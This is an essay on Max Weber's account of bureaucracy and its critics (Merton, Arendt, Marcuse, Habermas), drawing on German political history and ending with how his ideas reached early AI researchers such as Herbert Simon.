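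Weber also argued in the speech that officials who took over a mine would inherit the employer's daily quarrels with the workforce and would soon think as employers do. He called conditions in the state-owned mines the worst of all, but blamed nobody for them. He said that in the same position he too would lose his temper and, as a true bureaucrat, claim to know better than "these blockheads" what was good for them. He offered no figures, and somebody in the hall called out in protest. The argument is still reasonable, because it depends on how the job changes the person who holds it, however honest he is.

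### The passage of 1917

Weber returned to the subject during the war, in his essay on parliament and government. He argued against literary intellectuals who expected an organized, cooperative economy to replace the disorder of private capitalism. Whatever they intended, he wrote, the result would be more officials. State ownership would not break open the steel shell of industrial work, because the management of state-owned firms would become bureaucratic as well. A miner in a private mine could sometimes get help from a public authority with an interest in opposing his employer, but a miner in a Prussian state mine had nobody to turn to. Separate private and public bureaucracies could keep each other in check, but without private capitalism they would merge into a single hierarchy.

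Weber writes that a lifeless machine is "congealed spirit," and that only this gives it the power to force people into its service and to determine their working day. "Spirit" here translates *Geist*, which also means mind. In a power loom, for example, someone's thinking about how the loom should move is fixed in the metal, and the weaver has to keep up with the machine. The editors of the English translation find the phrase odd and suggest that it may allude to Karl Marx, who wrote of congealed labor time, or to Weber's friend, the sociologist Georg Simmel.

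Bureaucratic organization is the living machine, and it is congealed spirit as well. Somebody thought out its specialized tasks, its regulations and its ranks, and the people who now fill the posts have to work as the design requires. For Weber the loom's power over the weaver comes from the thought built into it and not from the iron, so an office can have the same kind of power although it consists of people and paper. Together, he writes, the two machines are manufacturing "the housing of that future serfdom" to which people may perhaps have to submit, as powerless as the slaves of ancient Egypt. ("Housing" is the translator's word for *Gehäuse*, the shell of 1905.)

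Weber attaches an italicized condition to this prediction. People may have to submit *if* they hold that good administration and provision for their needs by officials is the ultimate and only value that should decide how their affairs are run. By "good" he means good in the purely technical sense, and he concedes that bureaucracy achieves this incomparably better than any other structure of rule. Only people who also want something else, such as a say in their own affairs, therefore have a reason to resist it, and they may accept somewhat worse administration to get what they want. Being well provided for is one substantive standard among many, and Weber feared that it would crowd out the rest.

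This condition makes the passage much less fatalistic than the image suggests. Soon afterwards Weber calls the advance of bureaucracy unstoppable, but even unstoppable growth in the number of officials does not by itself turn people into serfs. He describes serfdom only as a possibility that lies "in the womb of the future."

The Vienna speech makes the condition less comforting. If life as a cog produces people who need order and nothing else, the machine gradually creates the attitude that makes them submit to it, and fewer people would want to refuse even though they could at any time.

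In Weber's 1906 essay on Russia, the shell of serfdom was still empty. In the passage that Baehr quotes, it fills as economic progress slows, free land and free markets run out, and the masses become "compliant." Weber thus made the danger depend mainly on economic conditions in 1906 and on what people value in 1917.

Company welfare schemes appear in both texts. In 1917 Weber expects them to tie workers to their firms, as a pension might if workers lost it on leaving. He also expects an increasingly rigid structure of ownership to tie people to their class, and thinks the state may one day tie them to their occupations. Elsewhere in the essay he calls the state pensions of Bismarck, the chancellor who had unified Germany, certainly admirable, but he objects that Bismarck introduced them while using the police to smash the unions through which workers could have spoken for themselves.

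### Why Weber expected it to last

Weber nowhere sets out his case for the permanence of bureaucracy step by step, but it can be put together from *Economy and Society* and the essay of 1917:

1. Large states, firms and armies have tasks that need continuous work by experts.
2. Bureaucracy does this work better than any other form of organization.
3. Organizations that do without it lose to those that have it.
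4. Once it exists, rulers and ruled both come to depend on it.
5. So it may pass from one master to another, but nobody dismantles it.

Weber knew that government needs experts only above a certain size. In a small Swiss canton, citizens could take turns at governing. The United States had long managed with party appointees who knew little beyond how to win elections. Weber explained that the country could get by with even the most amateurish management as long as its economic opportunities seemed limitless, and he thought that this time was ending. One objection is that bureaucracy probably creates some of the work that makes it necessary, since a state with trained inspectors can decide to inspect things it would otherwise have left alone.

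### The dispute over efficiency

Much of the argument over whether bureaucracy works best began with a translation. In Parsons's English version, Weber says that bureaucracy can attain "the highest degree of efficiency." Sager and Rosser report that the word "efficiency" does not appear in the German, where Weber calls bureaucracy *formally* the most rational way of exercising domination. An office can be formally rational and still achieve very little. The correction does not settle the dispute, though, because Weber also claimed that bureaucracy was technically superior, including in speed and cost.

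In Vienna, Weber used the English word "efficient" to challenge admirers of German officialdom. He said that France and America had partly corrupt officials and that Germans mocked England's night watchman's government, yet all three countries had done far better in the world than Germany with its upright civil service. He was judging by national power, which depends on much besides officials, so the comparison is weak evidence about administration. But he clearly did not believe that the most correct bureaucracy must produce the best results.

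In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton explained how the qualities Weber listed can defeat their own purpose. An organization needs officials who follow its rules reliably, so it trains and rewards them for doing so. In time they come to treat the rule as an end in itself and apply it where it frustrates the aim behind it. Merton called this the displacement of goals. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, the pilot who flew Admiral Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen wanted to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalization bureau held that he had broken his residence by leaving the country, although he left to serve on Byrd's American expedition to Antarctica.

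Weber might have answered that a better rule would have solved Balchen's problem. He acknowledges in parentheses that the bureaucratic apparatus creates obstacles to handling each case in the way that best suits it, but says this does not belong in the present context. Merton's objection would apply even to well-written rules, because if reliability and rigidity come from the same training, an organization cannot easily have one without some of the other. Merton described a mechanism and gave examples but did not measure how often the damage outweighs the benefit. Sager and Rosser mention a related criticism by the German sociologist Renate Mayntz, who thought Weber had neglected the informal side of organizations, where people depart from the official scheme because of their own values and needs.

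Peter Evans and James Rauch (1999) provide statistical evidence in Weber's favor in *Bureaucracy and Growth*. They studied 35 developing countries from 1970 to 1990, using expert judgments to rate each country's main economic policy agencies on a "Weberianness" scale. The scale measures how far the agencies recruited on merit and offered predictable, rewarding long-term careers. Countries with higher scores grew significantly faster, even after Evans and Rauch allowed for average income and education at the start of the period.

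This is good evidence that a civil service chosen on merit serves a poor country better than one filled with politicians' friends. It is less conclusive about cause and effect, because 35 countries is a small sample and the experts gave their ratings afterwards, when they may have thought better of officials in countries they knew had prospered. The scale also covers only recruitment and careers. Evans and Rauch did not test whether an office works better the more "dehumanized" it becomes, which is the part of Weber's claim that Merton's argument challenges most.

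### Competition and imitation

Weber thought that competition spread bureaucracy, and political parties were among his examples. Joseph Chamberlain's electoral organization in England, the American party machines and the German Social Democrats had all built up staffs of officials. The French parties had not, and Weber blamed this for the misery of French parliamentary life. In 1917 he also wrote that the World War meant the victory of the bureaucratic form of life throughout the world, and that Germany owed its superiority to having become more bureaucratic than other nations. Germany lost the war the following year, but this does not refute him, since its enemies had greater resources and had built large wartime administrations of their own.

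Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983) took the title of *The Iron Cage Revisited* from Parsons's phrase, but they rejected competition as the main reason large organizations of their time were so alike. They argued instead that governments and funders insist on certain arrangements, managers who are unsure what works imitate organizations that seem successful, and professionals carry the same training from one employer to the next. None of this has to make an organization work better. One of their cases was a public television station that adopted the divisional structure of a business corporation. Its executives doubted that the new structure was more efficient but believed it would make the station look more businesslike to the companies it dealt with.

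If DiMaggio and Powell are right, the spread of bureaucracy is poor evidence that it works better than the alternatives, though it may still be very hard to escape. A hospital that would lose its license without a records department is no freer to close that department than one that would lose its patients. But the remedy depends on why a form of organization persists. If it persists because regulators require it and managers copy it, regulators can change the requirement, whereas abandoning a form that persists because it works best means accepting worse results.

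### Dependence and the change of masters

The individual official depends on the apparatus for his whole livelihood and outlook. Weber calls him a small cog in a ceaselessly moving mechanism that he can neither start nor stop, and says that he shares an interest with all his colleagues in keeping it going. The public depends on the apparatus because nobody outside it has the necessary training and practice. If it stops, the result is chaos that untrained replacements can hardly manage.

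The followers of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin hoped to end domination by destroying public documents. Weber thought this naive, since people would still have the habit of obeying the accustomed rules. After a defeat or a revolt, whoever restores order appeals to that habit among officials and subjects, and if the appeal succeeds, the bureaucracy starts working again.

Because the apparatus is impersonal, it will also work for anybody who gains control of it. An enemy who occupies a country only needs to replace the top officials. When Bismarck resigned in 1890, he saw to his surprise that the ministers whom he had made wholly dependent on him carried on as if one part of a machine had been exchanged for another. France had changed masters repeatedly since Napoleon, and its administration had remained essentially the same. Weber concluded that revolution, in the sense of creating entirely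 new forms of authority by force, was becoming more and more impossible, and that coups d'état were taking its place. (Whether anybody really commands such an apparatus is a separate matter.)

Weber also appealed to history. In 1917 he wrote that once bureaucracy had achieved complete and sole dominance, it had disappeared only along with the whole culture that supported it. He named China, Egypt, the later Roman Empire and Byzantium. Three of these four cultures had gone, so the exception covers most of his examples. China is a doubtful case, because its imperial system had collapsed in 1912 while Chinese culture survived. Weber regarded all four bureaucracies as much less rational than the modern kind. A Chinese mandarin, for example, had a literary education and no specialist training. His belief that modern bureaucracy would be even harder to remove therefore rests on his argument about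 expertise, since no modern bureaucracy was old enough to test that belief.

Weber wrote that most Russian soldiers no longer wanted to fight but had to, because other people controlled their food and the material means of war. By the end of 1917 the Russian army had fallen apart, which counts against his claim that control of supplies keeps people in their places. The Bolsheviks then built a new army with the help of thousands of the tsar's former officers, which fits his claim that new masters need the old experts.

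Particular offices have proved easier to abolish than bureaucracy in general. The United States closed its Civil Aeronautics Board, which had decided air fares and routes, at the end of 1984. The board's officials lost their power without the chaos that Weber predicted, but passengers still depended on airlines, which were large organizations with their own hierarchies, files and specialists. In a 1917 polemic against people who wanted more bureaucracy, Weber called the trained official's power "absolutely unbreakable." Such cases better fit his earlier claim, in *Economy and Society*, that bureaucracy is one of the hardest social structures to destroy.

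## Who directs an impersonal order

An institution that is hard to abolish may still have somebody in charge. On Weber's account, people in a market obey pressures that no one commands, while an office has a head who gives orders but usually knows less than the officials under him. Later readers often mix these accounts with "rule by nobody," a phrase from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who was concerned with whether anyone is accountable for what an office does.

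### The cloth merchant and his rivals

Weber's best example of a change that nobody directs is a story in *The Protestant Ethic* about the textile trade on the European continent. Until about the middle of the nineteenth century, peasants wove cloth at home and brought it to a merchant in the town, who paid them the customary price. Middlemen came to his warehouse to buy it. The merchant worked perhaps five or six hours a day, earned enough for a respectable life, got on well with his competitors and spent a good part of each day at the tavern.

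Then a young man from one of the merchant families changed his methods. He went out to the villages, chose his weavers carefully and supervised them closely, which turned them from peasants into laborers. He visited his customers in person, fitted the cloth to their wishes, and relied on low prices and large sales. The change required no new machines, and in several cases known to Weber it began with a small sum borrowed from relatives. The other merchants distrusted him and sometimes spread stories about his past, but those who would not follow his example went out of business.

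Suppose, with invented figures, that each merchant spends 8 coins on a bolt of cloth, sells it for 10, and sells 500 bolts a year, earning 1,000 coins. The young man's weavers spoil less cloth, so his cost falls to 7. He charges 9, still makes 2 coins a bolt, and sells 1,500 bolts, earning 3,000 coins. An older merchant who keeps his price at 10 loses his customers. If he lowers it to 9 but keeps his old methods, he makes 1 coin a bolt and his income halves. So he and the others copy the new methods, until one of them cuts his price to 8 to win a customer back. At that price, a merchant using the old methods earns nothing, and one using the new methods earns 1 coin a bolt and must sell 1,000 bolts to make what he used to make on 500.

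None of the merchants wanted to do twice the business for the same money. The young man began the process but cannot stop it, because his rivals would ruin him too if he went back to the tavern. Buyers are better off, since they pay 8 coins for cloth that used to cost 10. Earlier in the book, Weber states the general rule that a manufacturer who acts against the norms of the market for long will disappear from it as surely as a worker who cannot adapt to them will lose his job.

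The merchants could have prevented this only by acting together. If all had held the price at 10, they would have kept their incomes and their free afternoons. But each would have gained by breaking the agreement, so somebody would have had to enforce it. Medieval guilds often had that power, and some limited the number of looms or apprentices a master could keep.

### Masterless slavery

In *Economy and Society*, Weber calls subjection to an impersonal order "masterless slavery." He is explaining why the churches distrusted capitalism, and his examples are the wage worker and the debtor whose mortgage bank raises its money by selling bonds. A slave has a master, and a priest can tell the master to be merciful. A farmer who owes money to a neighbor can ask him for another month. But if the farmer borrows from a bank funded by bonds that investors trade, he does not know who holds the bonds,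 and the holders do not know him. A clerk who let him off would have to let other borrowers off too, and before long the bank could not pay its bondholders.

Weber concludes that one can question such an institution on moral grounds but cannot, in principle, question the conduct of any individual in it, because each person must do what circumstances require or face economic ruin.

The word "slavery" exaggerates, because a worker, unlike a slave, can leave one employer for another. Weber's point is that a worker who does so remains in the labor market. He does not claim that slaves were better off.

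Weber also excuses individuals too readily. In the invented example, the young man earned 3,000 coins before his rivals copied him. He could have paid his weavers an extra coin for every bolt and still made 1,500, which is 50% more than the old merchants made. He lost that choice only after the price fell to 8, when paying one more coin a bolt would have wiped out his profit. So Weber's excuse is good for a small firm with many competitors but rather poor for a firm with few.

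*Max Weber on the Market's Impersonality and Ethic*, an article in *Max Weber Studies*, argues that Weber did not apply his impersonal model of the market consistently, and that his description of actual markets reflects a different model. In his cloth trade example, the old merchants were friends who broadly agreed on how to do business, and even the newcomer won his customers partly by visiting them. "Masterless slavery" therefore describes the market as an ideal type that real markets match to varying degrees.

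### Owners and lobbies

Many critics of capitalism would reply that the market does have masters, the owners and lobbyists who shape its rules. Weber agreed with much of this. He wrote that the growth of bureaucracy had very often led to a hidden plutocracy, with wealthy donors backing the party organizations of England and especially the United States. He also mentioned the English breweries and, in Germany, heavy industry and the Hansa League, an association of business interests. In his economic writings he treated prices as the result of power struggles in which money is a weapon.

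Weber also thought that only businessmen knew more about their field than officials did. An official whose statistics are wrong suffers no direct economic loss, while a manufacturer who miscalculates may lose his firm. A company's secrets are also safer in its books than a government's are in its files. For these reasons, he says, state measures often have unintended effects on business, or interest groups that know the field better make them ineffective.

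However, people can often influence the rules without directing the result. If the cloth merchants persuaded the government to put a duty on foreign cloth, they would all earn more for a while, but each would still have to keep up with the others. If they obtained the legal right to fix the price and keep out newcomers, only weavers and buyers would be under pressure, and they could name the people responsible. Weber's phrase suits the trade with the duty fairly well, but not the one with the legal cartel.

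### The ruler as amateur

In an office, unlike a market, somebody has a formal right to give orders. Weber calls whoever holds this right the "political master" and says the master faces trained officials as a dilettante faces an expert. He thinks this holds whether the master is a king, an elected president, a parliament or a people voting in referendums. He cites Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose decrees abolishing serfdom came to nothing because officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. The Russian tsars could seldom achieve anything lasting that displeased their officials. Ministers ran their departments like rival provinces and sent the tsars piles of memoranda that the tsars were in no position to judge.

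A ruler can lose control in this way without any open disobedience. For example, a minister who wants to cut the cost of school meals might ask her department how to do it. The officials offer three plans, two of which would cause a scandal, and she chooses the third. She made the decision, but the officials chose her options, and she doesn't know whether there was a fourth plan.

Officials increase this advantage by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. Weber accepts that some secrecy is necessary in diplomacy, in war and for firms with competitors. But he says that officials defend the "official secret" fanatically even where nothing justifies it. The Shah of Persia's treasury officials made budgeting a secret doctrine and wrote in a secret script. Prussia generally published only statistics that could not hinder its officials' intentions, and its church authorities threatened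 to punish pastors who let outsiders see a reprimand.

Weber concluded that an absolute monarch is weaker against his officials than a constitutional one, because he gets all his information from them, while a king with a parliament also hears public criticism of the administration. In 1917 Weber added that a monarch without a powerful parliament can check what officials tell him only by asking other officials. He thought that Edward VII of Britain and Leopold II of Belgium, by keeping strictly to parliamentary forms, had far more real power than monarchs who tried to govern in person.

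Leopold is a bad example. Weber's evidence for his success is the giant colonial empire he acquired, but Leopold ruled the Congo until 1908 as his own possession, outside the Belgian parliament's control. The example better shows what a ruler can do without parliamentary oversight. Weber admits that neither king was an ideal character, but does not mention the enormous number of Congolese who died under Leopold's rule.

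Still, the officials do not simply rule in the monarch's place. Weber did not infer their power from their indispensability, since slaves were just as indispensable where they did all the work, and they had no power. He left open whether the power of officials was growing everywhere. A ruler can replace an inconvenient official, because others are always waiting for promotion, and officials without private wealth can seldom afford to lose their posts. A ruler can also play the experts off against one another. Many rulers set up councils in which experts had to argue a case from every side, and Frederick William I of Prussia made his ministers submit written opinions, on which he scribbled his decisions. Such a ruler still knows less than his officials about any single matter, but he has a good chance of finding out what they disagree about.

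### Does the apparatus serve any master?

German history soon tested Weber's claim that a bureaucracy will work for anyone who gains control of it, even an occupying enemy.

On March 13, 1920, a naval brigade that the government had ordered to disband marched into Berlin. Its leaders made Wolfgang Kapp, a conservative official from East Prussia, chancellor. The army command would not fire on fellow soldiers, and most of the ministers fled. But senior officials in the Berlin ministries refused Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not pay out money on his signature, although by Weber's rule the bureaucracy should have worked for him once he held the chancellery. The government's supporters and the trade unions called a general strike, which about 12 million people joined. Kapp gave up after four days and fled to Sweden.

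Weber's theory of legal authority helps to explain this. If officials owe obedience to rules rather than persons, a man who takes over the chancellery with soldiers has no claim on their obedience. Weber's statement that the apparatus will serve whoever controls it is therefore true only if control includes a plausible claim to the office. The evidence is mixed, however. Many officials in the eastern provinces sided with Kapp. Some of those in Berlin may have been waiting to see who would win, and the strike might have defeated him even if every ministry had obeyed.

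The French and Belgian troops who occupied the Ruhr in January 1923 met similar resistance. The government in Berlin told its officials there not to obey the occupiers, and the railwaymen refused to run the trains. The French brought in their own railway staff and expelled more than 100,000 people, many of them officials and their families. The resistance lasted until September and helped ruin the German currency. An occupier may therefore have to do much more than replace the top officials, at least while the officials' own government still gives them orders and pays them.

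In 1932 and 1933 most German officials kept working for whoever took control of the government, as Weber had predicted. In July 1932 the national chancellor, Franz von Papen, used an emergency decree signed by President Hindenburg to remove the elected government of Prussia. The Prussian officials obeyed, and the unions did not strike. The following January Hindenburg lawfully appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor. A law of April 1933 dismissed political opponents and most officials it classed as Jewish from the civil service. Estimates put the share of officials who lost their posts at around 2 percent, though it was far higher in the upper ranks in Prussia. Nearly everyone else stayed, and many hurried to join the Nazi party.

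Kapp had soldiers but no lawful title, while Hitler had both a lawful title and a private army. In early 1933 about six million Germans were also out of work, which made a general strike hard to imagine, and in May the new government destroyed the unions. Many officials welcomed a government that promised order and an end to party quarrels, and others were afraid. These cases don't show how much of the obedience was due to legality alone. But if much of it was, the need for a lawful title is a weak protection, because a ruler who comes to power lawfully can then change the law.

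Weber thought an official should object to an order he believes is wrong, but if his superior insists, duty and honor require him to carry it out as if it matched his own deepest conviction. Weber meant this for officials who worked under politicians, and he expected the politicians to bear the responsibility. By the summer of 1933, Germany had no parliament that could hold those politicians to account, and Weber's rule made matters worse because it had no point at which the official should refuse.

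Hitler gave special commissioners and party agencies powers that overlapped with those of the ministries, and his cabinet met for the last time in February 1938. Fixed areas of responsibility no longer settled who decided what, so officials competed to guess what he wanted. The German civil service served a new master, as Weber had said it would, but in doing so it became less of a bureaucracy in Weber's sense.

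### Arendt's "rule by nobody"

Hannah Arendt, who wrote her doctorate under Weber's admirer Jaspers, described bureaucracy as rule by nobody in *The Human Condition* (1958). She added that this is not necessarily an absence of rule and could be one of the most cruel and tyrannical kinds. She explained why more fully in *On Violence* (1970). Older political thought classified governments by whether one person, a few or many ruled, and one of its definitions of tyranny was government that does not have to account for itself. Arendt argued that bureaucracy is the most tyrannical government by that definition, because no one is left to give the account.

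Domination in Weber's sense needs a person who gives the orders. He wrote in *Economy and Society* that the top of a bureaucracy always includes an element that is not purely bureaucratic, such as a monarch who inherits his position, an elected president, or an owner who bought or founded the firm. He would have seen a bureaucracy with nobody at the top as one whose head had stopped doing his job.

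Suppose a pension office rejects a widow's claim because her husband died a week before completing the required years of work. The clerk points to a regulation. His superior says the ministry wrote it, the ministry says it follows from the statute, and the members of parliament who passed the statute never thought of such a case. Arendt's phrase describes the widow's experience well. But the minister could change the regulation, or ask parliament to change the statute, and neither would go out of business by doing so. In that respect she is better placed than the farmer with the mortgage. Weber's description is more useful to her because she can use it to work out where to complain.

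Weber came closest to Arendt when he wrote about Germany under the Kaiser. The monarch believed that he governed in person, which gave his officials cover to enjoy the privilege of "exercising power without control or responsibility." Weber considered this a defect of the German constitution that Britain had avoided, while Arendt thought it was inherent in bureaucracy. Weber's view may hold better at the top of the state, since countries differ a great deal in how easily voters can remove their leaders. Arendt's view seems more accurate lower down, where even in a well-run democracy a person like the widow may never find out who was responsible.

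Weber and Arendt also disagreed about what an official owes to his own conscience. In 1961 Arendt attended the trial in Jerusalem of Adolf Eichmann, who had organized the transport of Jews to the extermination camps. His defense presented him as a small cog in a machine. She accepted that bureaucracies tend to turn people into cogs, but she argued that a court tries a person and can ask him why he agreed to become one. In her view, an adult who obeys a government supports it, so she did not mean "rule by nobody" to excuse the officials who take part in it. Weber's ethic of office works only if someone higher up accepts the blame, and hardly anyone would in the case Arendt was writing about.

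### A parliament that can ask questions

Weber looked for remedies in the design of institutions. In 1917 he blamed Bismarck for leaving Germany with a powerless parliament. A parliament that can only refuse money and complain, Weber wrote, takes up what he called negative politics. It confronts the administration like a hostile power, receives as little information as possible, and becomes an assembly of grumblers and know-alls. Able people have no reason to enter it. He thought those who called the German parliament too poor in quality to deserve power had confused cause and effect.

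Weber wanted parliamentary committees to have a right of inquiry, so that they could summon officials and outside experts and question them under oath. Such hearings partly make up for the members' lack of expertise. A member who could not design a railway signal can still listen to two engineers who disagree and ask each what is wrong with the other's reasoning. A committee seldom has to use the right, because officials who know it exists answer ordinary questions more fully. Weber thought a minority should be able to demand an inquiry, because a majority will not willingly investigate its own government. The 1919 constitution, which he informally helped prepare, allowed one-fifth of the Reichstag's members to do so.

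In November 1919 a committee of the National Assembly called Hindenburg, the wartime commander, to explain Germany's defeat. He ignored the question and read a prepared statement claiming that the army had been "stabbed in the back," and the hearing helped spread this legend. In 1975, by contrast, a United States Senate committee under Frank Church obtained secret files from the intelligence agencies and established that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders. Congress then set up permanent committees to supervise the agencies. The right to question officials is probably worth little without documents to check their answers against. It also helps less when all the experts have the same training and employer, because legislators then hear no disagreement among them.

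### Leaders who answer in person

Weber thought a state needed someone to decide its direction as well as control over its officials. He held that even an excellent official is useless at this if he approaches it in an official's spirit. An official proves himself by carrying out orders he disagrees with, but a political leader who did so would deserve contempt. A leader must be able to tell his master, whether king or people, "Either you give me this instruction or I resign." Weber believed that men with the mentality of officials had governed Germany since Bismarck's resignation, and that this explained its policy failures better than autocracy did. He thought a strong parliament would supply better leaders, because party struggle trains people to fight for a cause in public and to take the consequences.

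In 1954 the British minister of agriculture, Sir Thomas Dugdale, resigned after an inquiry criticized how his officials had handled some farmland at Crichel Down. The state had bought the land for bombing practice before the war, and a member of the family that had owned it wanted it back. The case became the standard example of a minister taking responsibility for what his department had done. But members of his own party were also angry with him about the policy, so he may not have resigned purely on principle, and few ministers have since resigned for what their departments did. A minister with tens of thousands of subordinates cannot know most of what they do. Resigning over something she could not have known is a ritual, but if ministers never resign, nobody at the top answers for the department.

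By 1919 Weber wanted the people to elect the president of Germany directly, so that the president would have his own authority against officials and party machines. According to his widow's biography of him, Weber told General Ludendorff that in a democracy the people choose a leader they trust, who then tells them to be quiet and obey. Afterwards, Weber said, the people can judge the leader, and if he has made mistakes, he goes to the gallows.

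Germans elected their president directly, choosing Hindenburg in 1925 and again in 1932. From 1930 he used his emergency powers to let chancellors govern without a majority in parliament, and then he appointed Hitler. The constitution allowed two-thirds of the Reichstag to ask the voters to remove the president, but it never did. Weber's remedy for rule by officials, a directly elected president, had become a way around the parliament that was supposed to control them. Mommsen, in an earlier book on Weber and German politics (1959), argued that Weber's ideas about leadership had helped, if only marginally, to make Germans willing to support a leader like Hitler. That is hard to prove, and Weber always wanted a working parliament beside the president.

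### Two hierarchies instead of one

Weber's last safeguard was to keep private business and the state separate, so that their bureaucracies could check each other. He thought that abolishing private capitalism would make the steel shell tighter. Independent craftsmen owned their tools and knights owned their weapons, but factory workers do not own their machines, nor soldiers their guns, nor university laboratory assistants their instruments. Weber held that this separation is the common basis of the modern firm, army, state and university, and that it makes the people in them dependent on whoever controls the equipment. State ownership transfers the machines to a single owner, which also owns the guns, rather than returning them to the workers.

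A worker who quarreled with that owner would have no other employer to go to and, like Weber's Prussian miner, nobody to appeal to. If business people are the only experts who know more than the officials, abolishing private business would also deprive the head of state of the best source of information that the officials do not control. This follows from what Weber says about the ruler as amateur, though he does not draw the conclusion himself.

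The Soviet Union confirmed much of this. Leon Trotsky, one of its founders, wrote from exile in 1936 that where the state is the only employer, opposition means death by slow starvation. He blamed Stalin's bureaucracy but continued to defend state ownership. There is some doubt about the cause, because the Soviet government had also abolished free elections, independent courts and free unions, any of which might have given a dissenting worker some help even if the state had owned every factory.

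When the British state took over the coal mines in 1947, the miners kept an independent union, and the government that now employed them still had to face the voters. They did better than the Prussian miners Weber discussed, and won a large pay increase in the national strike of 1972. When they struck again in 1974, the prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election over who governed the country, and lost office. Most of the British economy was still private, so this case does not show what would happen if the state owned everything.

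Private firms do not always act as a check on the state. Most German industry stayed in private hands under Hitler. Its owners had the separate organizations, money and expert knowledge on which Weber's safeguard depends, but most of them cooperated with the regime. The chemical company IG Farben built a factory beside the camp at Auschwitz and used prisoners as laborers. In 1917 Weber had claimed only that private and public bureaucracies worked against each other "at least potentially."

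## How Weber's idea reached writers on computers and AI

Weber died in 1920, decades before the first electronic computer, so any influence he had on writers about AI came through books and other readers. His work reached English readers in pieces. Parsons's translation of *The Protestant Ethic* appeared in 1930, part of the Vienna speech in 1944, and the main chapter on bureaucracy in 1946, in Gerth and Mills's selection. The 1917 essay on the living machine had no complete English translation until 1968, so for almost forty years people who didn't read German could know about the iron cage without having come across the living machine.

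The phrase "iron cage" is so familiar that its use is poor evidence of Weber's influence. Baehr lists books that apply it to scientific management and the men's movement, and one that puns on it in the title, *The Ironist's Cage*. Citations are better evidence, although authors sometimes add one for decoration or leave out a book they know well. The most useful evidence is a passage in which a writer quotes Weber and argues with him. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse wrote one that also mentions computers.

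### Marcuse's lecture and Habermas's reply

Marcuse left Germany in 1933 and joined Max Horkheimer's Institute for Social Research, the home of the Frankfurt School. In 1964, the centenary of Weber's birth, German sociologists devoted their congress in Heidelberg to him, and Marcuse gave one of the lectures. In *Industrialisierung und Kapitalismus* (1965), he accused Weber of passing off one social order's way of reasoning as reason itself. *Diskussion zum Thema* (Weippert, Bendix and colleagues, 1965) records the debate on the lecture in 38 pages, nearly twice the length of the lecture. The participants included Mommsen and Benjamin Nelson, to whom Parsons later wrote about the iron cage.

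The English version, in Marcuse's *Negations* (1968), follows a text he revised in 1965. It starts from formal rationality, which Weber defines by calculation alone. Marcuse points out that Weber also treats two historical facts as technical requirements, namely that private firms control production and that workers who own no equipment have to sell their labor. Neither follows from the idea of calculation. Marcuse says that by Weber's own definition, a fully planned economy ought to be more rational than capitalism, where private interests and the market limit what anyone can calculate. He concludes that Weber built the values of capitalism into a definition he presented as neutral.

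Marcuse's argument about planning is weak because he does not address Weber's objection about the lack of real prices. His argument about the workers is stronger, since a cooperative dairy whose members own the equipment can keep accounts as exact as any private firm's.

Marcuse then quotes the 1917 passage on the machine as "congealed spirit" and asks whose thought is built into it. "Technology is always a historical-social project," he writes, and the people who dominate a society put their purposes into a device while designing it. A new owner who keeps the design would therefore inherit those purposes.

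The historian David Noble later gave an example in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways of automating a machine tool. One recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back. The other, numerical control, ran on instructions that a programmer wrote in an office. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control partly because it took control of the work away from machinists. But the Air Force, which paid for much of the development, also wanted parts too intricate to cut by hand, so there was also an engineering reason for the choice. Cases like this make Marcuse's claim plausible for particular machines but do not establish it for technology as a whole.

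Unlike many later readers, Marcuse quoted Weber's condition that people may have to submit *if* good administration is the only thing they value. But he thought Weber was wrong to blame technical reason for the shell, which came from domination. He thought that people could abolish the arrangement because they had made it, and that automation might one day free them from most necessary labor. The later editors of Marcuse (1941) note that at that time he still regarded technique as politically neutral and thought democratic reform could put even bureaucratic methods to good use.

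Near the end, Marcuse writes that capitalism's formal rationality "celebrates its triumph in electronic computers," which calculate everything, whatever the purpose, including the chance that everybody will be annihilated. He adds that they serve as instruments of political manipulation. Whether he said this in Heidelberg is uncertain, because the English follows the revised text. The remark seems to conflict with his main claim that no tool is neutral, since a computer that calculates for any purpose looks like a neutral tool. He might answer that the demand to make everything calculable is already a purpose, and that it suits whoever is in charge.

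Marcuse says in an aside that the economy still needs living people as consumers, though they are already partly unnecessary as producers. He does not develop the thought, but it is closer to present worries than the remark about computers.

Jürgen Habermas answered Marcuse in *Technik und Wissenschaft als "Ideologie"* (1968), an essay for Marcuse's seventieth birthday. He too began with Weber, who introduced the concept of rationality to describe capitalist business, private law and bureaucratic rule. Habermas argued that if domination is part of technology itself, as Marcuse held, a free society would need a different science and different machines. Marcuse had hinted at a science that would treat nature as a partner, but Habermas doubted that such a science was possible. He thought tools extend what any human body does with its hands, legs, eyes and brain, so no particular ruling class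 could have invented their basic logic.

Habermas thought the danger lay in the relation between two kinds of action. People choose effective means to an end when they work, but they rely on shared norms, which they can discuss and change, when they deal with one another. Suppose a county uses software to decide which village schools to close. The program can work out the cost per pupil, but it cannot settle whether a village ought to have a school. If officials present a closure as a necessary result of the figures, they turn a question for the residents into one for specialists, and the residents may stop thinking of it as theirs. On this view, the county could keep the software as it is, as long as people kept arguing about what it was for.

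Habermas's version is easier to apply, because one can find out whether a public debate took place, while it is often hard to say what purposes a design contains. But it may understate the software's influence. Marcuse would have noticed that a program that reports only cost per pupil has already influenced what the residents will argue about.

Weber clearly influenced both of them, but they wrote as philosophers of society about industrial technology in general.

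### Herbert Simon and the Logic Theorist

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics, is probably the best single link between Weber and AI. In 1955 and 1956 Simon, Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw devised the Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. James March and Simon (1958) discussed Weber in *Organizations*.

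March and Simon credited Weber with founding the modern study of bureaucracy and described his interest in terms close to their own. They thought he wanted to show how bureaucratic organization overcomes the "computational" limits of individuals. Simon's best-known idea is that nobody can consider every option and its consequences, and that an organization helps by giving each person a small part of the problem. A clerk who issues a baker's permit, for example, looks at the oven and the wall and never has to think about the town's finances. March and Simon complained that Weber paid too little attention to what human beings are like, and they gave more space to Merton and other sociologists who had studied how rules can have unintended results.

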